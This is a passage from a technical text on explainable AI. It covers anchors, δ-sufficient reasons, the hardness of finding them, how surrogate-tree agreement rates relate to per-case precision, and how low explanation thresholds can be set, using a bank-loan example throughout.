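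Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, report that for text the widely used software takes a shortcut and chooses the shortest rule that passes, because calculating coverage requires a collection of documents. In their example, a model rates a restaurant review as positive, and the anchor is the four words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. They also tested the method on linear text classifiers, where the right answer is known, and proved that an idealised version includes only words that count towards the prediction, starting with the most influential.

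### Two probabilities of 95 percent

Since the program estimates precision from samples, it can't be sure that a rule really reaches the threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore require that

Pr[precision(A) ≥ 0.95] ≥ 0.95.

The 0.95 inside the brackets means that the network must give the same output for at least 95 percent of the inputs that match the rule. Because the program estimates this percentage from samples, the 0.95 outside the brackets means that it must be 95 percent confident that the rule passes. More samples increase this confidence but don't change the rule's true precision.

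The precision threshold and the permitted chance of error are easy to confuse because δ can stand for either. Ribeiro and colleagues write τ for the threshold and δ for the chance of error, which they set at 0.05. In most later work on sufficient reasons, δ is the threshold.

For a single rule chosen in advance, 59 matches in 59 samples would be enough. A search over many rules needs more samples, for the same reason that picking the best of many surrogates does.

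### How anchors perform

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on new data for three kinds of model and three data sets. Average precision was between 93.4 and 99.7 percent, so the model's output usually stayed the same when an anchor applied. Average coverage, the share of inputs to which an anchor applies, varied far more, from 1.1 to 28.6 percent. The lowest precision and coverage both came from a neural network that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again.

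The 26 students in their user study could answer "I don't know" instead of predicting the model's output. After seeing one anchor for a model that predicts income, the students made predictions in 43.1 percent of cases, and all of these were right. After one LIME explanation, they made predictions in 89.2 percent of cases, but only 68.3 percent of these were right. Anchors did not always lead to more accurate predictions, however. On the re-arrest data, about 98 percent of the students' predictions were right after a single explanation of either kind. After two explanations of the income model, LIME was slightly ahead, with 89.9 percent right against 87.4 percent for anchors.

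Cases close to the network's cut-off need long anchors. One model gave a man a 57 percent probability of earning more than $50,000, and his anchor used nine of his twelve features. The anchor is accurate, since almost any change would have reversed the prediction, but it explains little about predictions for other people.

Two anchors with opposite predictions can also apply to the same input. If both rules use the same domain, their precision limits how often this happens, because every input in the overlap is an exception to one of them. If each rule covers 10 percent of inputs with a precision of 95 percent, each has exceptions on at most 0.5 percent of inputs, so the overlap is at most 1 percent of inputs.

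### Why finding the smallest set is hard

The most direct way to find a smallest δ-sufficient reason is to try every set of features. A network with 33 features has about 8.6 billion such sets. If every feature is binary, it also has about 8.6 billion possible inputs, and calculating the exact probability for the empty set means running the network on all of them.

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether a δ-sufficient reason of a given size exists is complete for the class NP^PP, so no general method is likely to avoid this difficulty. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. The "NP" part comes from searching through possible sets, and the "PP" part from counting the completions of each set. The proof concerns logical circuits, but the result also applies to neural networks because they can simulate such circuits. It holds for every threshold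 strictly between 0 and 1.

Sampling avoids most of the counting, because a few thousand completions are usually enough to tell whether a set's probability is well above or well below the threshold. Finding a small set is still hard. Wäldchen and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set even remotely close to the smallest size. The running time of such an algorithm grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt. With d features, the best possible guarantee is hardly better than a set at most d times the smallest size, which listing all the features already achieves.

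These results describe the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works for every network, but a particular loan network may still be easy to explain.

### Decision trees

For a decision tree, the probability for one set is easy to calculate by adding up the shares of completions that follow paths to the right output. Even so, Arenas and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm finds a smallest δ-sufficient reason for every tree. The same is true of subset-minimal sets when the threshold is part of the problem. Allowing exceptions makes these sets harder to find, because at 100 percent it is easy to find one by removing features one at a time.

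Monotone models, in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 can never turn an approval into a refusal, are a useful exception. If such a model approves an applicant and the features are independent, fixing a feature that is 1 can never make approval less likely, and fixing one that is 0 can never make it more likely.

If a set reaches the threshold but contains a smaller set that also does, a search that removes one feature at a time won't stop at the larger set, because the analyst can always remove at least one of the extra features. If one of them lowers the probability, removing it won't reduce the probability. If they all raise it, the analyst can remove any one, because the rest keep the probability at least as high as it was for the smaller set.

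The two-feature example has this structure if x1 stands for having no other loan. Fixing a feature can still lower the probability in that example, but each feature pushes the output in a known direction, which is enough for the search to work.

Arenas and colleagues also translated the search into a logical formula and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make such a formula true. This could handle practical examples despite the discouraging theory. *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models* (Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds a smallest set for a tree in time that grows steeply only with the number of end points for whichever output has fewer. The search would therefore be feasible for a large tree with only a few ways to refuse an applicant. The paper proves a similar result for lists of rules, where the number of rules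 matters instead.

### Linear models

In a linear model, it is hard to calculate the exact probability that fixing a given set of features will preserve the output, but it is easy to see which features to fix if all inputs are equally likely. Subercaseaux and colleagues score each feature by how much its present value helps the decision compared with the opposite value. A smallest set then consists of the features with the highest scores.

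In their example, a model outputs 1 when

5x1 + x2 − 3x3 + 2x4 − x5 ≥ 5.

The case is (1,0,0,1,1), and its sum is 6. Each feature's score is the amount by which changing that feature would reduce the sum. The scores are 5 for x1, 3 for x3 and 2 for x4. They are −1 for x2 and x5, because changing either would increase the sum by 1. With nothing fixed, the probability of the output 1 is 1/4. Fixing x1 raises it to 1/2, also fixing x3 raises it to 7/8, and adding x4 raises it to 1. At a threshold of 0.8, the smallest explanation is therefore x1 and x3.

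For larger models, the analyst can estimate these probabilities by sampling, which is unreliable only when the true value is very close to the threshold. Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing the threshold at random from a narrow range around δ. Their algorithm then finds a smallest set for the drawn threshold, with a small chance of failure. They argue that a customer who asks for 95 percent would hardly object to 94.9997 percent. A bank that must guarantee 95 percent can set the whole range above 95 percent.

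The method is fast in theory, but Subercaseaux and colleagues acknowledge that it takes a lot of computation for 500 features, with a range of 10 percentage points on either side and a 1 percent chance of failure. It also requires each feature to be equally likely to be 0 or 1. For linear models with any independent features, however, they prove that every locally minimal set is also subset-minimal, so checking single removals is enough. The random threshold does not help with decision trees, where the search itself is the hard part.

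### Averaging over all cases

So far each set of features has explained one case. Bassan and colleagues also define a global δ-sufficient reason, which is a single set of features for the whole domain. For each case x, the analyst fixes those features at the values they have in x and calculates the usual probability. The set qualifies if the average of these probabilities is at least δ:

E_x [ Pr_z( f(z) = f(x) | z has the same values as x on S ) ] ≥ δ.

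E_x is the average over cases drawn from D, and z is also drawn from D. Ordyniak and colleagues use "global" differently, to describe particular feature values that lead to a given output, without reference to any one case.

The average is easy to calculate when there are two outputs. If the network approves a fraction p of the inputs that have the same values on S, an approved case in this group has a probability of p and a refused case 1 − p. The average for the group is therefore p² + (1 − p)².

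In the two-feature example, the empty set puts every input in one group with p = 3/4, which gives a global value of 9/16 + 1/16 = 5/8. Fixing x1 splits the inputs into two equal groups. Applicants without another loan are all approved and have an average of 1, while those with another loan have an average of 1/2, so the global value is 3/4. Fixing x2 also gives 3/4, and fixing both gives 1. The global value never falls when a feature is added. Fixing x1 did weaken the explanation for the case (1,1), but gains in the other cases outweighed that loss.

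Bassan and colleagues prove that this holds for any domain. Adding a feature splits a group into smaller ones, whose shares of approvals average out to the original group's share, p. Because p² + (1 − p)² is a U-shaped curve, its average over the smaller groups can't be lower than its value for the original group.

As a result, removing features one at a time does produce a subset-minimal global set. On a fixed data set, this is fast for any model that runs quickly, including a neural network. Finding a subset-minimal set for a single input has no fast solution unless P = NP, even on a fixed data set. Bassan and colleagues also show that, if the features are independent, a fast method can find a global set whose size is within a bounded factor of the smallest.

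The speed comes partly from using a data set as the domain, but this can make a feature look more important than it is. If every applicant in the data has a different income, fixing one applicant's income leaves only that applicant. The network's output then can't vary, so income gets a perfect global value whether or not the network uses it. To get a meaningful value, an analyst needs to group incomes into bands or use a richer domain.

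Thresholds below 100 percent may also allow a very large number of subset-minimal global sets, whereas a threshold of 100 percent allows exactly one. Bassan and colleagues consider a model that outputs whichever value most of its features have. With 33 binary features and a suitable threshold, all of the more than 1.1 billion sets of 17 features are subset-minimal. Readers who see only one of them learn little about the features left out.

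### What the average hides

The global value is how often a person who knows only the features in S would guess the network's output correctly by picking at random, in the proportions that occur among matching inputs. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, show that this person makes at most twice as many mistakes as somebody who always guesses the most common output among those inputs.

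This also shows how the value can be high without any information about the case. If a network approves 95 percent of applicants, the empty set has a global value of

0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905.

The empty set is a global δ-sufficient reason at a threshold of 90 percent. The probability is 0.95 for each approved applicant and only 0.05 for each refused one, but there are too few refused applicants to lower the average much.

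Raising the threshold to 95 percent does not solve the problem. Suppose that 10 percent of applicants have low savings, and that the network refuses half of them and nobody else. Savings alone then has a global value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. But every refused applicant has low savings, and applicants with low savings are as likely to be approved as refused, so the explanation predicts refusals no better than chance. Averaged separately, the value is 0.97 for approved applicants and 0.50 for refused ones.

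## From a surrogate's agreement rate to the explanation of one decision

An agreement rate describes thousands of decisions, but a refused applicant wants to know about one. A common way to explain that one decision is to follow the applicant through the surrogate tree. In *ReasonX*, for instance, the explanation of a case is its path, the answers that lead from the first question to the leaf that gives the tree's output. For the path to explain the network's decision too, the network should give the same output to most applicants with that path, which is claim (b). An agreement rate of 90 percent does not guarantee this.

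### A leaf where the tree is always wrong

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 applicants end up on the second line of the three-line tree because they have low savings, own property and have been clients for more than three years. The tree approves all 50, but the network refuses them. If the two models also differ on 50 of the other 950 applicants, they still agree on 90 percent. But if one of the first 50 asks why the bank refused the loan, the tree can't explain the refusal, because its path for that applicant ends in "approve".

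The bank can catch this error by comparing the two outputs for that applicant before it shows the path. A leaf where the tree is wrong half the time is harder to notice. Suppose 200 applicants reach a "refuse" leaf, the network refuses only 100 of them, and the models agree everywhere else, so the agreement rate is again 90 percent. For each of the 100 applicants the network refuses, the two outputs match and the path looks right, even though the network approves the other 100 applicants who share it.

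The overall rate hides both problems because it is a weighted average:

overall disagreement = sum over all leaves of (share of inputs in the leaf × disagreement within the leaf).

If the tree disagrees with the network on 10 percent of inputs, it can disagree on every input in a leaf that holds up to 10 percent of them. Burger uses the same formula for squared errors in regions around a case. In his experiment with artificial data, the error in the region closest to the case was twice the average, but that region held only about 4 percent of the inputs, so it contributed less than a tenth of the total error.

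The formula also shows why a tree-building program may leave a leaf with high disagreement unsplit. TREPAN, the algorithm of Craven and Shavlik, ranks leaves by this contribution. It splits a leaf with 60 percent of inputs and 10 percent disagreement, which contributes 0.06, before a leaf with 5 percent of inputs and complete disagreement, which contributes 0.05. TREPAN also tests individual leaves, and stops splitting one when there is enough evidence that the network gives at least 95 percent of the inputs there the same output. But the tree can reach the limit of 15 questions before every leaf passes this test.

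Agreement can vary between groups of people as well as between leaves. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports gaps of up to 7 percent between groups in four data sets, so the average overstated how good the explanations were for some people. An error in a rare region can become common later. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that a modest shift in the domain towards such a region is enough to expose the error. If the second line covered 200 of next year's 1,000 applicants instead of 50, and agreement on the other lines stayed the same, the overall rate would fall from 90 to about 76 percent.

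### An agreement rate for each leaf

One remedy is to report the agreement rate for the applicant's own leaf. If the tree and the network agree on the applicant, this rate is also the precision of the path. *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors* (Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl, 2022) gives each leaf an interval for its rate, because the average over a test set does not indicate whether the models will agree on a particular input.

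Agreement rates calculated from the cases used to build the tree are too high, and a leaf may contain only five of those cases. Johansson and colleagues therefore set aside a third of the training data. They treat the network's output for a new input as unknown and calculate the rate twice, once for each possible output. Suppose, in a simple version of this method, that 19 set-aside cases reach a "refuse" leaf and the network refuses 18 of them. Counting the new input as an approval gives 18 refusals in 20, and counting it as a refusal gives 19 in 20, so the interval runs from 90 to 95 percent. If only four cases reach the leaf and the network refuses them all, the interval runs from 80 to 100 percent. Johansson and colleagues use a refinement of this version that can pool leaves with similar scores.

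The method was tested on a network with 91,456 parameters that predicts whether a molecule blocks an enzyme involved in human metabolism. Some leaves of the tree had high agreement and narrow intervals, while others had lower agreement or wide intervals. A chemist could use the paths to the better leaves and ignore the rest, but could not have told them apart from the tree's overall agreement rate alone.

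### How high the overall rate must be

A high enough overall rate does guarantee good paths for most cases, as Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, proved. Let ε be the share of exceptions that an explanation may have, and γ the share of cases whose explanations may fail. (Blanc and colleagues write δ instead of γ.) Their lemma assumes that all features are binary and that all inputs are equally likely:

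If the tree disagrees with the network on at most a share εγ/2 of inputs, then for all but a share γ of cases, keeping the features on the tree's path fixed and varying the others changes the network's output in at most a share ε of completions.

For 90 percent precision in 90 percent of cases, ε and γ are both 0.1. The tree may then disagree with the network on at most 0.5 percent of inputs, so the agreement rate must be at least 99.5 percent.

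To see why the lemma holds, take a case x and a completion z that keeps the features on its path. Both reach the same leaf, so the tree gives them the same output. If the network gives them different outputs, it must disagree with the tree on x or on z. An explanation can therefore fail in only two ways:

1. The tree and the network disagree on x itself. This happens in at most εγ/2 of cases, which is no more than γ/2.
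2. They agree on x but disagree on more than a share ε of the inputs in its leaf. Such leaves can hold at most γ/2 of all inputs, since otherwise they alone would contain more disagreement than the lemma allows.

Together, these failures affect at most a share γ of cases.

A more careful count shows that 99 percent agreement is already enough. If the models disagree on more than 10 percent of the inputs in a leaf, every explanation in that leaf is spoiled, but the leaf has fewer than ten inputs per disagreement. In any other leaf, a disagreement spoils only the explanation of the input where it occurs. Each disagreement therefore spoils at most ten explanations, so disagreement on 1 percent of inputs spoils at most 10 percent of explanations.

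| Agreement rate | Cases guaranteed 90 percent precision by the lemma | The same by the more careful count |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | 0% | 50% |
| 99% | 80% | 90% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 95% |

Craven and Shavlik's tree for votes in Congress matched its network more closely than their other trees did, agreeing on 95.9 percent of test cases. Even if that rate were exact for the whole domain, the more careful count would guarantee 90 percent precision for only 59 percent of cases.

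These rates are sufficient but not necessary. If the disagreements are spread evenly, the tree agrees with the network on 90 percent of the inputs in every leaf. Every input on which the two agree then has a path with 90 percent precision, and they agree on 90 percent of all inputs. The guarantee requires a much higher rate because it must hold for the worst possible arrangement of the disagreements.

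If there are two outputs, a 90 percent agreement rate guarantees that the paths' average precision over all cases is at least 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent. This follows from applying the calculation for global sufficient reasons to each leaf, with the leaf's agreement rate in place of the share of approvals. However, "approve everyone" also reaches 82 percent if the network refuses 10 percent of applicants.

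Blanc and colleagues point out that the link between trees and explanations holds for any distribution of inputs, not only when all inputs are equally likely, but the completions must be drawn from the same distribution used to measure the agreement rate. A bank that measures agreement on last year's applicants can't apply the lemma to completions in which income and age vary independently.

### Testing one path directly

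A tree that agrees with the network on 99.5 percent of inputs may be too large to build. If every path has 20 questions, the tree has more than a million leaves, but each applicant's explanation needs only 20 answers. Blanc and colleagues therefore build only the applicant's path. At each step, their algorithm picks the feature that most reduces the network's sensitivity to noise, which is the chance that the output changes when some features get new random values. It then runs the network on random inputs that match the applicant on every feature in the finished path, and returns the path only if few enough outputs differ from the applicant's.

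This way of choosing features avoids a weakness of the Anchors method. Suppose the output depends only on whether two features are equal. Fixing either one alone leaves the precision at one half, the same as fixing an irrelevant feature, so a search guided by precision may include many irrelevant features. But fixing one of the two reduces the sensitivity to noise, so the algorithm of Blanc and colleagues can find both.

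They prove a limit on the explanation's size that depends on ε, γ and the average size of the smallest strict sufficient reasons, but not on the number of features. The limit is too large to be useful for a network with 33 features, because one of its factors is 1/(εγ)⁹, which is 10¹⁸ when ε and γ are both 0.1.

The final test is more useful to the bank because it works for any path, even if the tree's overall agreement is poor or unknown. A high agreement rate just means a path is likely to pass. As with the agreement rate, 29 matches in a row are enough to claim a match rate of at least 90 percent with 95 percent confidence.

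Applicants usually can't run it themselves. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) studies outsiders who pool the decisions and explanations they receive and check them for consistency. It proves that they may need an impractically large number of queries, especially when there are many features.

### A bound for linear surrogates

The lemma allows some explanations to fail and does not identify which ones. Koriche and colleagues proved a bound that holds for every case, using a short linear formula instead of a tree. Each feature is either −1 or +1, as is the output of a network that makes yes-or-no decisions. The formula has at most k non-zero weights, including any constant term. Its value for the case must equal the network's output, a condition Koriche and colleagues call anchoring.

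A number σ sets how close the other inputs are to the case. Each feature independently keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)). When σ is 0, this probability is one half and all inputs are equally likely. When σ is 3, the probability is about 95 percent.

The bound connects the two errors that Koriche and colleagues distinguish. The surrogate's error (their "fidelity error") is a quarter of the squared difference between the formula's value and the network's output, averaged over these inputs. The explanation's error (their "relevance error") covers only the matching inputs, those for which the formula has the same value as for the case. For a yes-or-no decision, it is the share of them on which the network's output differs from its output for the case. The bound is

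explanation's error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × surrogate's error.

Because of anchoring, the formula's value on every matching input equals the network's output for the case. If the network's output on a matching input differs from its output for the case, the formula is wrong by the full distance between −1 and +1, which counts as an error of 1. The surrogate's error is therefore at least p times the explanation's error, where p is the probability that an input matches. Inputs that keep all k features always match, so p is at least 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k.

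For k = 5, the bound gives:

| σ | Chance that a feature changes | Factor | Largest surrogate error that guarantees 90 percent precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 32 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 27% | 4.8 | 2.1% |
| 2 | 12% | 1.9 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.27 | 7.8% |

The factor of 32 also applies to trees. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached by five yes-or-no questions contains 1/32 of them, so the disagreement rate within that leaf can be up to 32 times the overall rate.

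A larger σ tightens the bound but narrows the explanation. With 33 features and σ = 3, a typical input differs from the applicant's in only one or two features, so the guarantee mainly covers inputs nearly identical to the applicant's.

The surrogate's error measures differences in value rather than in decisions, so a formula that gives 0.2 where the network outputs 1 has an error of 0.16, although both favour approval. Matching inputs may also differ from the case in the listed features, because weights can offset each other. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, applicants with the values (+1, +1, −1) and (+1, −1, +1) get the same total.

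### Comparison with LIME and MAPLE

Koriche and colleagues tested two ways of finding anchored formulas, an exact solver and a faster approximate method. They trained networks on 16 data sets, eight with yes-or-no outputs and eight with numerical ones, and explained ten cases from each data set, with k = 5 and σ = 1. They compared the results with LIME and with MAPLE, which fits a linear formula to the cases that a random forest groups with the one being explained.

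LIME kept to five features, but its formula missed the network's output for the case in all 160 tests. In seven of the 80 yes-or-no tests, it missed by more than half the distance between the two outputs. LIME's surrogate error was often lower than the exact solver's, because anchoring did not restrict its choice of formula. Its explanation error was higher on 15 of the 16 data sets and equal on the other. Four of the data sets show the pattern:

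| Data set | Surrogate's error, exact solver | Surrogate's error, LIME | Explanation's error, exact solver | Explanation's error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS (re-arrest) | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Adult (income) | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Nomao (records of places) | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |

Across all the data sets, LIME's explanation error was typically 1.3 times the exact solver's. Results varied widely among the ten cases in each data set, so the individual figures are rough, but LIME's error was so consistently higher that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. More data did not help LIME. On the four data sets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, both of their methods had a lower explanation error with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000.

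MAPLE failed to match the network's output for the case being explained in 84 percent of tests. It doesn't limit the number of features in its formulas, which used 598 on average on one data set about cancer drugs. Its surrogate error was higher than the exact solver's on some data sets (0.284 against 0.107 on Credit Approval) and lower on others (0.188 against 0.224 on Nomao). Koriche and colleagues did not measure MAPLE's explanation error, so the experiments don't show which method's explanations are more precise.

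The anchored formulas had much lower errors than the bound guarantees. On Credit Approval, a surrogate error of 0.107 and a factor of 4.8 guarantee an explanation error of at most 0.51, but the measured error was 0.007. The exact solver's average explanation error was below 10 percent on five of the eight yes-or-no data sets, although its surrogate error was above 10 percent on all eight. But on Nomao, the network's output changed on more than a fifth of matching inputs, so five features were too few for 90 percent precision.

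## Choosing the fraction

A threshold of 100 percent would avoid many of the problems described so far, but exact explanations are often too long to use. Allowing a few exceptions shortens them much more for some models than for others.

### Why a simpler model has to differ somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that a surrogate can't be simpler than the network and also agree with it everywhere. He measures the complexity of a function f by K(f), its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes it. His "complexity gap theorem" is:

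If K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x.

The constant c depends only on the choice of programming language. If g gave the same output as f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f. Then f would have a program of length K(g), which contradicts the assumption that its shortest program is longer than that.

The theorem guarantees only that the surrogate and the network disagree on at least one input. Suppose the loan network has 33 yes-or-no features, which allow about 8.6 billion inputs, and makes the same decisions as the three-line tree except on 1,000 inputs scattered at random. A program that reproduces the network has to specify those exceptions, which takes about 24,000 bits, so the tree is far simpler than the network. But if all inputs are equally likely, the two disagree on only about one input in 8.6 million.

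The theorem also compares the surrogate with the shortest program for the network's decisions, which may be much shorter than a printout of the network. A network with 1,360 weights could make exactly the same decisions as the three-line tree, in which case K(f) would be small. No general method can calculate K, so the bank can't use the theorem to find out whether its own network is this simple. It will learn more by fitting a tree and measuring the agreement rate.

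Suppose a function is random, with a separate coin toss deciding its output for each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. Rao states that, with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, every explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of outputs disagrees with the function on at least a quarter of inputs.

This is too strong for long explanations. An explanation that copies 60 percent of the table and gives the more common output for the rest matches at least 80 percent of the table. But Rao's proof works for explanations up to about 18 percent of the table's length. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits, and each has a tiny chance of matching three quarters of the coin tosses, so if k is small enough, probably none of them does.

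A standard result in information theory gives the length needed for other thresholds. For a large table of coin tosses, matching a fraction δ of the outputs takes about 1 − H(δ) of the table's length, where

H(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ).

The length comes to 19 percent of the table for 75 percent agreement, 53 percent for 90 percent agreement and 92 percent for 99 percent agreement. Allowing exceptions on a tenth of inputs nearly halves the length, but half of a table with 8.6 billion rows is still useless as an explanation.

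Trained networks can be much more regular than random functions. Craven and Shavlik's small trees matched their networks on most test cases, but a tree of that size would match a large random function on barely more than half of inputs. Rao suggests that complex systems may behave like random functions in some regions of their inputs. In a surrogate tree, such a region would appear as a leaf where agreement stays near one half no matter how many questions the analyst adds.

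Rao also concludes that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error at once. The complexity gap theorem alone doesn't establish this if "error" means the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the network give different outputs, because one mismatch in 8.6 million is negligible for most purposes.

### How many features the exceptions save

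Izza and colleagues measured how much shorter feature-set explanations become as the threshold falls. They trained decision trees on public data sets and explained up to 500 cases from each. For each case, they found the smallest set of features that reached each threshold, treating all inputs as equally likely. The table gives averages for four of the data sets.

| Data set | Features in the data | Questions on the tree's path | Features needed at 100% | At 95% | At 90% |
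|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase (spam email) | 57 | 8.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Kr-vs-kp (chess endgames) | 36 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Adult (income) | 12 | 10.7 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Letter (printed letters) | 16 | 11.8 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 |

On the spam data, allowing 5 percent exceptions halves the length of the explanation. On the letters data, it barely shortens it, and most of the reduction comes from replacing the path with a strict sufficient reason, which has no exceptions. A path can be longer than necessary because it may test the same feature twice or test features that make no difference to this case. For this reason, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) argue in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* that even the predictions of decision trees need explaining. An analyst who finds a path too long should look for a strict reason before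 accepting any exceptions.

Lowering the required fraction can shorten explanations more when the model is more complicated. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, studied random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees. They started from a strict sufficient reason for each case and removed features one at a time, as long as the estimated precision stayed at or above 95 percent. On radar data with 34 features, the average explanation shrank from 21.5 features to 2.9. On German credit records it shrank from 12.3 to 3.2, and on records of re-arrests from 7.9 to 5.8.

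They also used a 99 percent threshold to explain small neural networks that tell two handwritten digits apart. For the network that distinguishes 0 from 8, the average explanation fell from 28.8 pixels to 10.1, although the program ran out of time in 11 of 100 tests. For 2 and 6, it fell only from 18.6 to 12.0. The strict reasons in these experiments had no superfluous features but were not necessarily the smallest, so some of the reduction might have been possible without allowing exceptions. This doesn't affect the decision-tree figures, because both the strict and the relaxed sets there were the smallest possible.

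Accepting a threshold below 100 percent can make an explanation much shorter when most of the features in a strict reason only rule out rare events. Suppose the network approves everyone with high savings unless the applicant has at least one of five problems, such as a recent bankruptcy. Each problem affects one applicant in 100, independently of the others and of savings. A strict reason for an approval has to list high savings and the absence of all five problems. High savings alone have a precision of 0.99⁵, or 95.1 percent, so a threshold of 95 percent reduces the explanation from six features to one. But the shorter explanation omits bankruptcy, which an applicant may need to know about.

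Lowering the threshold below 100 percent does not shorten explanations when every relevant feature matters equally in every case. One of the random forests learned a task called parity5+5, in which the output depends on whether an odd number of five features are 1, and another five features are irrelevant. If one of the five relevant features is free to vary, the output is as likely to change as to stay the same, so an analyst cannot leave that feature out at any threshold above 50 percent. The forest learned the task only approximately, and its explanations shrank from 6.8 features to 6.4.

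These differences are a reason not to use one threshold for every model. Poyiadzi and colleagues point out that an analyst can either set fixed limits on a surrogate's complexity, agreement rate and coverage or trade them off against each other, depending on what the user needs. The same choice applies to feature sets. On the spam data, lowering the threshold from 100 to 95 percent made the sets 3.7 features smaller and reduced average precision to 96.1 percent, a loss of about one percentage point per feature removed. Lowering it again to 90 percent lost nearly three points per feature. On the income data, the first step lost nearly three points per feature and the second more than six. An analyst willing to give up to two points of precision for each feature removed would choose 95 percent for the spam filter and 100 percent for the income model.

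### Several claims at once

The guaranteed fraction falls quickly when claims are combined. Two claims that each hold on 90 percent of inputs may hold together on only 80 percent, because their exceptions may fall on different inputs. Both hold on 81 percent if the exceptions are independent, and on 90 percent if the exceptions coincide. If k claims each fail on a fraction ε of inputs, they are guaranteed to hold together on only a fraction 1 − kε, so ten claims that each hold on 90 percent of inputs may never all hold on the same input.

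When a bank retrains its network, it can combine claims in this way without noticing. Suppose the three-line tree agreed with last year's network on 90 percent of applications, and the retrained network makes the same decisions as the old one on 90 percent. The tree may then agree with the new network on as few as 80 percent, so the bank should measure the rate again.

The same thing happens when one claim covers several cases. If the tree agrees with the network on 90 percent of inputs, the probability that it agrees on every one of ten independent cases is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

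| Agreement rate | All of 10 cases match | All of 100 cases match | Expected mismatches in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 1,000 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 500 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 10 |

If a surrogate tree matches the bank's network on 90 percent of inputs, a check of ten random files will find at least one mismatch 65 percent of the time, so a regulator who finds one has no reason to doubt the bank's figure. If the regulator wants all ten files to match in nine out of ten such checks, the agreement rate must be about 99 percent. If the ten files instead belong to applicants with nearly identical details, a tree with 90 percent agreement will probably be right about all of them or wrong about all of them, and the chance of ten matches can be as high as 90 percent.

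### What an anchor with exceptions rules out

A precision of 100 percent differs from anything lower in a more basic way, because the applicant can infer from a strict sufficient reason how the bank must treat other people. If the bank refused her because of low savings and no property, and this reason has no exceptions, it must refuse her neighbour too if the same is true of him. If it approved him, the explanation would be false. If the reason has a precision of 90 percent, he may be one of the exceptions.

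In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) turn this difference into a theorem. They begin with a class of models the recipient thinks possible, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of questions. Learning the model's output for one case rules out some of these models, and learning the explanation also rules out those for which the explanation would be false.

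Suppose we draw n inputs at random and list every pattern of outputs that the remaining models could produce on them. The explanation is "informative" if, for some n, there is a nonzero chance that it removes at least one pattern from the list. An earlier version of the paper based the definition instead on how well the remaining models can fit random outputs.

Three proven results apply to anchors, the rules with a stated precision described earlier. The results hold when the features are numbers and every region of possible inputs has some probability.

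- If the model may be a tree of any depth, anchors with a precision strictly between 0 and 1 are uninformative.
- If the tree has at most K levels of questions, anchors are informative at any precision.
- If the precision is exactly 1, anchors are informative even for trees of any depth.

The loan example shows why unlimited depth matters so much. The bank tells the applicant that low savings and no property lead to a refusal with 90 percent precision. She thinks of 1,000 other people who match the rule. A deep enough tree could approve all 1,000 by giving each of them a separate leaf, so small that the leaves together have almost no probability. It could still refuse exactly 90 percent of matching applicants overall. The explanation is therefore consistent with any combination of decisions about those 1,000 people.

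A tree with at most K levels has at most 2^K leaves. Once a sample is large enough to use them all, the tree has none left for adjusting the precision, so some patterns become impossible. An anchor with a precision of 1 rules out patterns more directly, because every sampled input that matches its rule must have the same output.

Günther and colleagues show that any finite number of anchors remains uninformative about trees of unlimited depth if the rules don't overlap.

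The theorem concerns what the applicant can rule out with certainty, so it matters less in practice than it may seem to. The deep tree in the example was designed around 1,000 particular people. If the network is already fixed and the applicant picks a matching person at random, the probability of a refusal is 90 percent. If the bank approved ten of 20 randomly chosen people who match the rule, the claimed precision is almost certainly wrong, because the chance of so many exceptions would be less than one in 100,000 if the claim were true. Günther and colleagues leave arguments from high probability to future research.

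The theorem also depends on features that can take any value in a range. Suppose instead that only 20 applicants could match the rule, all equally likely. A precision of 90 percent then means the network approves exactly two of them, which rules out any pattern with three approvals.

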